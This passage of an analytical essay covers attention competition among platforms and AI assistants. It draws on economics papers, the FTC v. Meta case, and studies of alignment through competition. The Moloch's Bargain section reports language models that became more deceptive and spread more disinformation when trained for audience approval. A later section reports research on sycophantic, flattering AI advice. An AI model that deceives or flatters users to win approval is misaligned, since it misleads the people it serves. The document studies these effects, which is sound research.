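Companies can also lose from the race. Suppose A = 0.6 and addictive features cost a company 5d² to develop (an invented figure). The table shows what a company earns if it must choose between d = 0 and d = 0.05.

| | Rival chooses d = 0 | Rival chooses d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company chooses d = 0** | 0.3000 | 0.2750 |
| **Company chooses d = 0.05** | 0.3125 | 0.2875 |

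Each company earns more by choosing 0.05, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and earn 0.2875 each, although each could have earned 0.3. The two apps that sent late-night alerts had the same problem. A joint cap of d = 0 would raise both companies' profits and increase the user's surplus from 0.142 to 0.218.

Ichihashi and Kim prove that a joint cap raises profits whenever addictive features cost enough. Above that cost, rivals also choose a higher d than a joint owner would, however much time users have. If addictive features cost nothing, a cap doesn't help the companies in this example, because each gets 0.3 with or without it. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that companies could agree to let users hide the number of "likes" or turn off infinite scrolling, although antitrust law may restrict such agreements.

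A government could limit people's time instead. With two rivals, lowering the cap from 1 to 0.6 would raise the user's surplus from 0.072 to 0.112, because users with less time are quicker to drop a service and companies have to be more careful. But a limit on total time would never end the race completely, since the companies would still compete for shares of that time. A separate limit on each service could. At A = 1, with a limit of 0.5 per service, a company would gain nothing by being more tempting than its rival.

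People can't get these benefits by limiting their own use alone, because companies design for millions of users and one person's restraint doesn't change the design. In the example, if one person cut their time from 1 to 0.6 while everyone else's stayed the same, that person's surplus would fall from 0.072 to 0.054.

### Language models trained to win an audience

The companies in this model choose addictiveness deliberately, but a company that trains an AI on whatever its audience prefers might get harmful behavior without choosing it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models, instructed to stay truthful, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

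For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two texts, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played each person using a different biography. El and Zou then trained the model on the texts that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. For each task, the trained and untrained models then wrote texts for 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked them for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of texts GPT-4o flagged before training and after the second method.

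| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

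Nine of the ten rates rose. Disinformation in Qwen's posts had the largest relative increase, 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the flagged errors were small. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news story said at least 78.

Training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. The number of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to about 57, even though the audience liked the trained model's posts slightly better. The first training method also reduced disinformation, to 6.64%. The two models started far apart and ended with similar rates, so the training may have moved both toward a style that this audience liked.

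Harm could also rise with almost no gain in success. In sales, Qwen's trained version won only 50.5% of its contests against the untrained version, where 50% would be a tie, yet it misrepresented products more often. By comparison, it won 57.5% of its social media contests. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. This makes the connection look tighter than it was, because the figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

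The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic traits such as age, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 5.7%.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests the gain in persuasiveness was real, but the test didn't cover the harms. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences might penalize false claims because they have outside knowledge.

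The experiment is better evidence about training for approval than about competition. Every contest had two entrants, so El and Zou never compared competition with monopoly. During training, both entries came from the same model. A monopolist could also train on its audience's preferences. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, which contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy, came from the company's own users. Competition would make services worse if it pushed companies to train for approval when they otherwise wouldn't, but El and Zou did not test this.

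### TikTok's arrival and Meta's response

TikTok entered the United States in 2018 with an algorithm-selected feed of short videos, mostly from strangers. Evidence about its effect on Facebook and Instagram came out in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over whether Meta was a monopolist. As TikTok became popular, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta responded by adding short videos, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends.

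Two of the conditions for a harmful race were present. Many people used several of these apps, and a Meta executive testified that the main ones had already signed up most Americans, so "the competition is about marginal time." When few people are still deciding whether to join, companies have less reason to make their apps worth joining.

Users also shifted large amounts of time between the apps. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of comparable countries without a ban, Facebook use did not change and Instagram use rose by about 25%. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Instagram use rose by 58% or 72%, depending on the measurement. After Nepal banned TikTok, more than 80% of the users surveyed in *Regulating Social Media* (2025)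 named Instagram as an alternative.

These figures show that the apps take time from one another, as business stealing requires. They don't show how much of the time people spent on TikTok came from other apps and how much came from sleep or friends, and the model's conclusion about competition depends on that split. They also don't measure how people felt afterward.

One experiment in the case comes closer to measuring how much people value the apps. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, paid people $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds over four weeks. For much of the time they gave up, they apparently valued the apps less than $4 an hour more than what they did instead. That difference may be small because the alternatives were good, so the result doesn't prove that the apps were bad for them.

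Meta's test of Reels is harder to reconcile with the theory. Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A feature that was addictive in Ichihashi and Kim's sense would have increased time spent but made people less willing to stay. Reels increased both time spent and willingness to stay, and Ichihashi and Kim show that competition improves services when companies compete with features that do both.

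That conclusion calls for caution because people may stay with an app they would be better off leaving. The control group could also still open TikTok, so the test compared Instagram with and without Reels in a world that already had short videos. Reels could help Instagram keep its users in that world even if they would have been better off had no company introduced such a feed.

The court also had to weigh what users said against what they did. In surveys, they told Meta they wanted more posts from friends. But when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20%, the time they spent there hardly changed. The court concluded that people really wanted Reels. It also accepted that feeds contained fewer posts from friends largely because friends were posting less. Time spent helps show which products compete, but as with the party guest and the potato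 chips, it doesn't show whether people are glad they consumed so much.

The FTC pointed out that users' opinions of Facebook and Instagram had worsened over the years. Meta's surveys asked people how satisfied they were and whether the apps cared about their users and were good for the world. The court gave the decline little weight because the scores mostly followed news about the company. For example, they rose when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth.

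Meta spent around $4 billion on Reels in 2024 to compete with TikTok. The shift to Reels also reduced Meta's advertising revenue in the short term, because Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of its apps. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". The model predicts heavy spending on nearly identical features when companies would all earn more by holding back. But companies also spend heavily and copy one another when they compete to offer something people like. Users benefited from having fewer ads, though perhaps only temporarily, since Meta has started to add more.

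According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the District Court ruled on November 18, 2025, that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently holds a monopoly. Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and at most 54% without YouTube. The court found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier. It left open whether the apps would be better with more competition, and the case did not concern whether they would be better with less.

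The FTC has appealed. In August 2026 Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Meta (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). In early October the FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

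### How AI assistants earn money

Whether AI assistants get into a similar race depends partly on what their owners gain from an extra hour of use. Ichihashi and Kim also analyze companies that charge a flat fee and earn nothing from attention. These companies all set d = 0, because raising d would make the service less worth joining and only lower the price people will pay for it.

Users aren't necessarily better off with fees, though. In the example with A = 0.6, each of two rivals can charge 0.067, which is what its service adds for someone who already has the other. The user keeps 0.084, compared with 0.112 when the services are free but somewhat addictive. At A = 1, the user keeps 0.020 instead of 0.072. A monopolist that charged a fee would take the entire benefit.

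Users are better off with the free services because someone who quits one addictive service benefits a lot from spending the saved time on the other. Each company then has to offer more to keep its users. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this holds whenever users have a fixed amount of time and no other use for it. The comparison counts only the net benefit users expect when they join, so it leaves out harm they fail to foresee.

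In late 2026, OpenAI's subscription for Dots works much like the flat fee in the model. Heavy and light users of a $20 plan pay the same, but heavy users cost more to serve because every task takes computing power. OpenAI therefore has a reason to finish tasks quickly. It also has a reason to make its agent hard to give up, since people who depend on it will renew. The flat-fee model leaves out this second incentive because its users decide only once whether to join.

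Under Meta's planned commissions, Muse could earn more from one quick, unnecessary purchase than from a long conversation. If a person had several such agents on their phone, each could steal business from the others by suggesting a purchase first. Limits on screen time would do little to prevent this.

Subscriptions also cover only some users, about 8% of those who use ChatGPT each week. The others may subscribe one day, but until then a company has to pay for their use in some other way. If it sells advertising, it gains when people use the service for longer, much as Facebook does.

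Facebook's experience suggests that advertising can be hard to replace. European regulators require Meta to offer versions of its apps without ads, which cost €7.99 a month on phones. Fewer than 0.01% of users had accepted the offer, according to the District Court. In a separate experiment, people who saw no ads on Facebook spent only 7% more time there, so most users don't seem to mind the ads much. The European offer removes the ads but not the features that keep people scrolling, so it doesn't show what people would pay for a less addictive feed.

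Far more people have been willing to pay for assistants, so flat fees are a realistic option for part of the market. But if companies charge some users and show advertising to the rest, they will earn more when people who can't afford a subscription stay online longer.

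## When competition makes AI providers serve their users

A race for attention starts when companies all want more of their users' time, but companies that want different things can restrain one another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user who can choose among several self-interested AIs may do almost as well as with a single AI built entirely for that user's benefit.

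### Biases that cancel out

Collina and colleagues model one user, who must choose an action, and several AI providers that know things the user doesn't. Each provider also cares which action the user chooses. In their example, a doctor gets advice from AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. Every company wants patients to recover, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

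Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value of the same outcome to provider i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are weights w₁, w₂, … (none negative, adding up to 1) and a constant c such that, for every action and every set of facts:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c - u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted mix of the providers' goals must therefore come within ε of the user's goal, even if no single provider's goal does. The mix only has to exist; nobody has to know the weights or combine the providers' answers.

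In the simplest version of the model, the user tests all the providers and picks one:

1. Each provider commits to a way of answering, as a company does when it releases a finished model.
2. The user works out how well each AI would serve them and picks the best.
3. The user acts on that AI's advice. Every provider gains or loses from what the user does, including the providers the user turned down.

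In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would have given them, minus 2ε.

An invented example shows why. Half of a doctor's patients do better on drug A and half on drug B. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one is worth 6. Each drug's maker values the patient's health just as the doctor does, but gets a bonus of 6 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug. The table gives the averages for three kinds of advice.

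| Advice the doctor follows | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe A | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Always prescribe B | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Prescribe the right drug | 10 | 13 | 13 |

If the maker of A were the only one with an AI, it would have the AI recommend A to everyone and get a payoff of 14. Once the maker of B has an AI too, it can win the doctor over with honest advice and raise its payoff from 8 to 13. The maker of A can't win the doctor back, because no other advice is better for the doctor than honest advice.

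Subtler forms of bias fail for the same reason. The doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the makers' payoffs add up to twice the doctor's value plus 6. With honest advice, the doctor's value is 10, so the makers' total is 26, or 13 each. If the doctor got less than 10, the total would be less than 26, so at least one maker would earn less than 13 and would gain by switching to honest advice. The general proof is the same argument with weights and an error term.

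Having two biased advisers isn't enough if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gets points only for a conviction and the defense lawyer only for an acquittal, 2 if the verdict is correct and 1 if it is wrong, so their payoffs add up to the judge's. If the prosecutor thinks no one else is advising the judge, the best plan is to reveal nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer, making the same assumption, calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent, which is just honest enough for the judge to acquit everyone the lawyer calls innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 points, the same as for convicting everybody without any advice. When the two lawyers take each other into account,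 every equilibrium gives the judge the full 2 points.

### Biases that all providers share

The condition also shows where competition stops helping. Collina and colleagues don't work out the following case, but it can be deduced from their definition in a few lines. Suppose that there are k providers and that provider i wants u + b·sᵢ, where sᵢ is something that only this provider cares about and b is how much it cares. With equal weights, the mix of goals is:

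u + (b/k)(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

If the sᵢ always add up to the same number, as they do when the doctor prescribes exactly one company's drug, the second term is constant and c cancels it, so the error is zero.

If every provider wants u + b·t, where t is the time the user spends, then any mix of their goals is also u + b·t, because the weights add up to 1. The smallest possible error is then half the range of b·t. This does not depend on k, so a hundred such providers satisfy the condition no better than one.

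For example, an assistant might answer a question in 10 minutes, which is worth 10 to the user, or draw the conversation out to 30 minutes, which is worth 8. Suppose every provider wants to maximize u + 0.2t, where u is the value to the user and t is the length in minutes. The short conversation is then worth 12 to each provider and the long one 14. If all of them offer the long one, a provider that switched to the short one would win the user but get 12 instead of 14. Long conversations are therefore an equilibrium however many providers compete. Short conversations are also an equilibrium, because the user would not choose a provider that alone switched to long ones, but every provider would prefer the equilibrium with long conversations.

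This deduction assumes that providers gain from the user's time wherever the user spends it. A company that earns only from time on its own service has a further reason to win users. If each person used one service and could judge it perfectly, this motive would push companies toward short conversations. When people use several services at once, it can start the race in the model of addictive platforms.

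Real companies probably have some biases that differ and some that they share. If one company's AI leans left and another's leans right, the two biases may cancel out, and so may each company's preference for its own shop. But if every company earned a commission on everything its agent bought, they would all want people to buy more, so this bias would not cancel out in the same way.

A single exception can be enough, however. A provider that wanted exactly what the user wants would satisfy the condition alone, with a weight of 1. A provider with the opposite bias could also be enough. A company that charges a flat fee and pays for computing power might want u - 0.1t, which makes the short conversation worth 9 to it and the long one 5, so it would offer the short one and win the user. With a weight of 2/3 on this company and 1/3 on one that wants u + 0.2t, the two biases cancel exactly. By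 this reasoning, users would gain more from variety in how AI companies earn money than from more companies that all earn it the same way.

Biases can also come from mistakes in training. Collina and colleagues show that if every developer tries to match the user's goal and errs at random, the average of many AIs will be close to that goal. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible sets of facts, however, their formula requires 415 AIs to be 95% sure of an error below 0.1. This bound is cautious, and an average with unequal weights might need fewer AIs. The result also depends on the mistakes being independent, but models from different companies often make the same ones.

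### Tests on moral judgments, films and opinions

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AIs can come closer to a person's views than any one of them. In a test on moral judgments, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model stood in for the user, with instructions to answer like an ordinary person with common sense. The same model played 100 AIs, each with a reworded version of those instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error (average squared difference) than the best single AI.

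The film test used the MovieLens dataset, where the user's goal was the average rating that real people gave each film. The best mix of AIs cut the error by 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average of all the AIs was worse than the best single one, so the gain depended on choosing the right weights. The test with individual people used OpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from the Pew Research Center. Researchers had already put the same questions to nine language models, and the best mix of the nine consistently matched a respondent's answers better than the best single model.

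These results make the condition plausible but don't establish it for any real market. The "person" in the ETHICS test was a language model, and rewording an instruction is a very mild form of misalignment. The tests also measured average error, whereas the condition limits the error for every action and every set of facts. None of the tests involved companies with something to sell. A mix of models can match people's opinions about films even if every company that owns one wants longer conversations.

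The researchers also computed the equilibria of markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome. Competition could therefore help users even in markets with only a few large companies, if their biases differed as much as those in the examples.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes demanding assumptions about providers and users. Providers must find the equilibrium of a very complicated game, and the user must get the most out of each AI and draw the right conclusions from what it reveals. The model also assumes that providers don't change an AI after releasing it, which fits a fixed chatbot better than an agent that remembers its user and changes over time.

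### Many users with different aims

People also want different things from the same AI. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that the result depends on whether providers can treat users differently. A provider can personalize an assistant using a person's past conversations, whereas a model that anyone can download is anonymous because it follows the same rules for everybody.

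With personalized models, the guarantee still holds under a condition much like the original one. Each provider's goal must split into parts, one for each user, and some weighted mix of the providers' parts for a given user must come close to that user's goal. In every equilibrium, each user then gets nearly what a perfectly aligned AI could offer using the information the providers have in common. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, so adding a few badly biased providers wouldn't break the guarantee.

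With anonymous models, everyone can do badly even when the same condition holds. Suppose two companies advise two investors, Dana and Lee, and one of 20 funds is the right choice for both. Choosing it is worth 1, choosing a wrong fund is worth nothing, and leaving the money in the bank is worth 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an investor who learns nothing leaves the money in the bank. The first company gains 0.25 if Dana chooses the right fund and 0.75 if Lee leaves the money in the bank. The second company's gains are the same with Dana and Lee swapped.

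If the first company's model names the right fund, both investors will hear it, and the company will get 0.25 instead of the 0.75 it would get by keeping quiet. The second company is in the same position, so both reveal nothing, and each investor gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalized models, the first company would tell Dana and the second would tell Lee. Both investors would get 1, and each company would get only 0.25. The companies would be better off if neither told anyone, but each gains by informing the investor it wants informed.

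Personalization protects users here only because the first company has a rival. Without one, it would inform Dana but not Lee and collect the full 1. A single commercial curator that knows everyone well can therefore exploit people one at a time. Even with rivals, the protection depends on people being able to switch.

Collina and colleagues prove that anonymous models can also serve everyone well under a stricter condition, in which each provider's goal is itself a weighted mix of the users' goals. If providers can reveal everything they know, each user's loss is at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any of these providers gives to that user. The bound is therefore weak for people whom every provider nearly ignores, because their λ is small.

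The researchers checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixes of more models came closer to a group's views, but some groups were harder to match than others. Among groups defined by political ideology, the "very conservative" group was consistently the hardest. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger under the stricter condition. With only one model, 1/λ for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 at best to more than 10,000 at worst. Even at 7, the guarantee would be weak, since an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models greatly reduced 1/λ because different models covered different groups.

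New users can also make existing users worse off in an anonymous market. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. It then stops telling either user anything, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalized models, new users don't weaken existing users' guarantees.

### Agents that check what platforms claim

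All these guarantees assume that users know how good each AI is before they choose. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users have to learn this from experience. In its model, a user agent asks several platforms for a recommendation, compares the replies and picks one. The platforms can exaggerate by reporting any value between an item's true value r and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent learns an item's true value only if its user consumes the item.

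If the agent takes reports at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim that its item is worth 1. The claims then contain no information, so the agent picks at random. The user gets the average item, and having more options to choose from helps little.

Zheng and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a running estimate of how much each platform exaggerates to its user. The agent subtracts this estimate from the platform's next claim, and after each purchase it moves the estimate part of the way toward the exaggeration just found. Suppose a platform always claims 1 for items worth 0.6, and the agent moves the estimate a fifth of the way each time. The estimate rises from 0 to 0.08 after one purchase, 0.144 after two and 0.357 after ten. The agent then values the platform's offer at 0.643, close to the true 0.6, even though the platform still exaggerates by the same amount.

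This is difficult because the agent needs a separate record for every platform, and each purchase tests only one. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately harsh case of 20 platforms and 10 rounds. The user's original platform is worth 0.5 in every round, one other is worth 1, and the remaining 18 are worth nothing. All 20 claim to be worth 1, and the agent learns a platform's true value after trying it once.

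In the first round the agent has no basis for choosing among the platforms, so the user gets an average of (1 + 0.5)/20 = 0.075. Before round t, the agent can have ruled out at most t - 1 of the worthless platforms, so at least 20 - t platforms with a top score remain, including the good one. The user's expected value in that round is therefore at most 1.5/(20 - t). This limit rises to 0.15 by the tenth round, so the user's average over the ten rounds is at most 0.15, compared with 0.5 for staying put.

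Part of the problem is that this agent keeps trying untested platforms after it has found the best one. But an agent that tried the platforms in random order and stayed with the best once it found it would still average only about 0.29 over ten rounds, and would need 19 rounds to beat staying on the original platform. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that, if platforms don't vary their exaggeration too much and the market really offers something better, enough purchases will make the user at least as well off as before. The number of purchases needed to guarantee this grows in proportion to the number of platforms. A user can reach it quickly by playing 30 songs a day, but not by buying a television every eight years.

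In a simulated market, 16 platforms learned how much to exaggerate. After 4,096 rounds, users whose agents kept records were better off by an average of 0.048 than if they had stayed on their original platform, though about a third of them were worse off. Users whose agents kept no records were worse off by an average of 0.039.

A second market used real Amazon listings for musical instruments, sorted into virtual platforms. Users did slightly worse on average than on their original platform, by 0.008 with records and 0.014 without. When platforms learn, the shortfall with records is small enough that it could be due to chance. The records clearly helped, but users still had no demonstrable benefit from the wider choice. The best item across all 16 platforms was only 0.039 better than the best on the original platform, and the agent lost more than that (0.046) through randomness in its choices,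 even when given every item's true value.

The Amazon result also depends on how the researchers measured value. They used the similarity between a product's description and the user's past purchases, which may have little to do with satisfaction. When they used predicted ratings instead, users gained about 0.009. When choices were less random, the original measure also showed a small gain, though again it could be due to chance. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that competition harms shoppers, but it shows that an agent can make its user worse off by searching among platforms that are all about equally good.

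### Competition over users' data

An agent could check platforms much faster if it also learned from other people's purchases. Platforms already learn this way, which changes how they compete. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) analyzes two platforms that want as many users as possible. Each platform chooses an algorithm that learns from its users' experiences which recommendations are good. Each user then picks a platform and stays there.

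Competition gives a lone user the best algorithm available, but it may not do so when there are many users, because a platform with more data can give better recommendations even if its algorithm is worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose a good algorithm is worth 5 to someone who uses it alone and 9 if everyone uses it, while a poor algorithm is worth 3 and 6. If everyone uses the poor algorithm, each person gets 6 and would get only 5 by switching alone. Nobody switches, even though each person would get 9 if they all switched together.

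Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that users always get at least what the best algorithm would give a single user. If the poor algorithm were worth only 4 with everyone on it, people would leave one by one for the 5 they could get alone with the best one. The paper also proves that users get at most what the best algorithm would give if everyone shared it. When platforms keep their data separate, any result between these limits can be an equilibrium.

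Making the platforms share their data removes the advantage of a large user base, but Jagadeesan and colleagues show that users can still fall short of the best result, because sharing weakens the incentive to explore. Suppose trying an unfamiliar song wastes 1 unit of a listener's time, but what the platforms learn from it is worth 0.05 units to each of 100 users. The trial is worth 5 units in total but only 0.05 to the listener. Everyone would rather use a platform that plays familiar songs and benefit from the other platform's experiments. To keep their users, both platforms experiment too little.

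A single curator with a wellbeing objective would avoid both problems, because it would have everyone's data and no rival to lose users to. A single commercial curator would have the same data but much less reason to use it for its users' benefit, because they would have nowhere else to go. With competition, users are at least guaranteed the quality that the best algorithm could achieve serving one person alone.

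### Whether people choose what is good for them

Competition gives providers a reason to offer whatever makes people choose them. In Collina and colleagues' model, that is whatever is good for the user, because the user tests every AI and judges the results correctly. If people judge AIs by something other than what is good for them, providers will compete on that instead.

Suppose a candid answer is worth 10 to a user but feels like a 6, while a flattering answer is worth 7 but feels like a 9. A user who picks the AI that feels best will choose the flattering one. If all the providers cared only about the user's wellbeing, none of them would want to flatter. But a single provider with other motives could draw the user away by flattering, and the others could win the user back only by flattering too.

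Experiments suggest that people prefer flattery, at least in the short run. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed people's choices between pairs of AI answers and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

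*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom read or received AI advice that took their side in a personal conflict. In one of the experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got less flattering advice. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

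These experiments measured reactions soon after a conversation. Someone who follows flattering advice for a year and loses two friends may come to distrust the AI that gave it, though they would find it hard to know whether the advice was to blame. Users can also object to flattery when they notice it, as many did when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025. Competition probably limits blatant flattery more than the mild kind that people mistake for good judgment. Competition would also work better if people chose an assistant by thinking about what they need rather than by how each answer made them feel.

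Even people who know what is good for them can end up with something they would rather not have. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By this usual measure, both apps were worth a lot to their users.

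The researchers then asked participants about deactivating other students' accounts at their university along with their own. On average, users were now willing to *pay* $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed. They used it largely because being the only one without it would have been even worse.

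This changes how to read the experiment in the Meta case, in which people gave up Facebook and Instagram for $4 an hour. Their friends were still using the apps, so the price measured how much they valued keeping up, not whether they were glad the apps existed. The students' answers are also limited. They came from one age group and covered only two apps, and people may misjudge how they would feel if everyone around them logged off.

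A rival app doesn't free people from such a trap, because no company can offer a student a campus where nobody uses TikTok. An AI assistant that someone uses alone is less likely to create one, since the user loses little if friends don't have it. But agents that compete for scarce things could. If half the people looking for an apartment have agents that answer new listings within seconds, the other half will need agents too, even if everyone would have preferred to search by hand. Having many excellent agents to choose from would not make searching by hand practical again.

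## How market structure changes what gets produced

Curators also influence what gets produced, because writers, video makers and sellers tend to make more of what gets recommended. For example, some European political parties said they had become more negative to suit Facebook's 2018 ranking. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that creators on a large short-video platform made more videos on the topics that the platform showed more often. The correlation across hundreds of topics was only 0.2, and some of it may arise because a platform can show more of a topic when more videos about it exist.

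When creators respond this way, errors in a curator's score do more harm. In the earlier example of a score biased toward outrage, outrage posts made up about 61% of those scoring above 3. If creators noticed the bias and raised the share of outrage posts in the pool from 10% to 50%, that figure would rise to about 93%.

### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can attract an audience in two ways. They can invest in quality (q), which takes effort and benefits users, or use tricks (g), such as sensational wording, which are cheaper and make the content worse. Both raise engagement. In the simplest version:

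benefit to the user = q - g/t + α

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is what an item made with no effort is worth to the user, and γ is the effort tricks take relative to quality, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Each creator makes one item and earns 1 if the platform shows it to the user. The platform picks the item with the most engagement among those that wouldn't leave the user worse off than watching nothing.

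Suppose there are two creators, t and α are both 1, and tricks are free. Each creator then adds tricks until the item is barely worth watching, which happens at g = q + 1, and the two compete on quality. Neither can settle on a fixed level, because the other could win by offering slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. A creator who picks 0.6 spends 0.6 on quality and has a 60% chance of winning, so it breaks even on average, as it would at any other level. The table compares the results with those of two other ways to choose what the user sees.

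| How the platform chooses | Average quality | Average tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

When the platform chooses at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators don't make any. The user gets a plain item worth 1, which is better than a well-made item whose tricks cancel out its value. Ranking by quality would be best, but a platform often can't observe quality directly.

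Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random choice whenever users are alike and α is positive, meaning that effortless content is worth something to them. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing under either method. A positive α is plausible for a friend's holiday photos but not for an investigation into a city's finances.

The average quality of what the user sees falls from 0.67 when tricks take no effort to 0.14 when they take half as much effort as quality (γ = 0.5), because creators divert effort from quality to tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula might improve quality, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. But in this example, users would not benefit from the better quality, because even more tricks would come with it. Their benefit is 0.08 when tricks take half as much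 effort as quality and zero when tricks take none.

The comparison can also change when users differ. In a version of the model based on viewing time, Immorlica and colleagues find that with two types of user, engagement ranking beats random choice in some cases but not in others. If many groups differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, each creator can realistically aim at only one group and has little reason to invest in quality for so few people. Engagement ranking can then produce even less engagement than ranking by quality would. A purely commercial curator might therefore gain by rewarding quality, if it could measure quality well enough.

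The model predicts that better content will also contain more tricks. To test this, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated how angry each tweet's writer seemed. Angrier tweets had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed. The researchers treated likes as a sign of quality, but anger may attract likes by itself, so these correlations only weakly support the prediction.

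### Paying creators for satisfied users

A second model, from *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023), gives a much more hopeful result. Creators choose what kind of content to make. The platform knows how well each item suits each user and shows everyone the few that suit them best. Users pick the one they like most, and its creator earns in proportion to their satisfaction. Under these conditions, competition among creators always leaves users with at least half of the total satisfaction they could have had.

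Suppose that ten creators serve 100 sports fans and nine groups of 9 people, each group with a different interest. If all ten creators make sports videos, each gets 10 viewers, and switching to a smaller group would bring only 9. So they all stay with sports, and only 100 of the 181 people get something they like. But the loss can't get much larger, because if the neglected interests were worth more in total than what the creators now earn, at least one creator could earn more by switching.

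Showing people more items improves the guarantee, because a longer list is more likely to contain something the user turns out to like. If tastes are fairly predictable and the platform shows five items, users get at least 54% of the best possible total. With ten items and much less predictable tastes, the formula of Yao and colleagues guarantees 78%.

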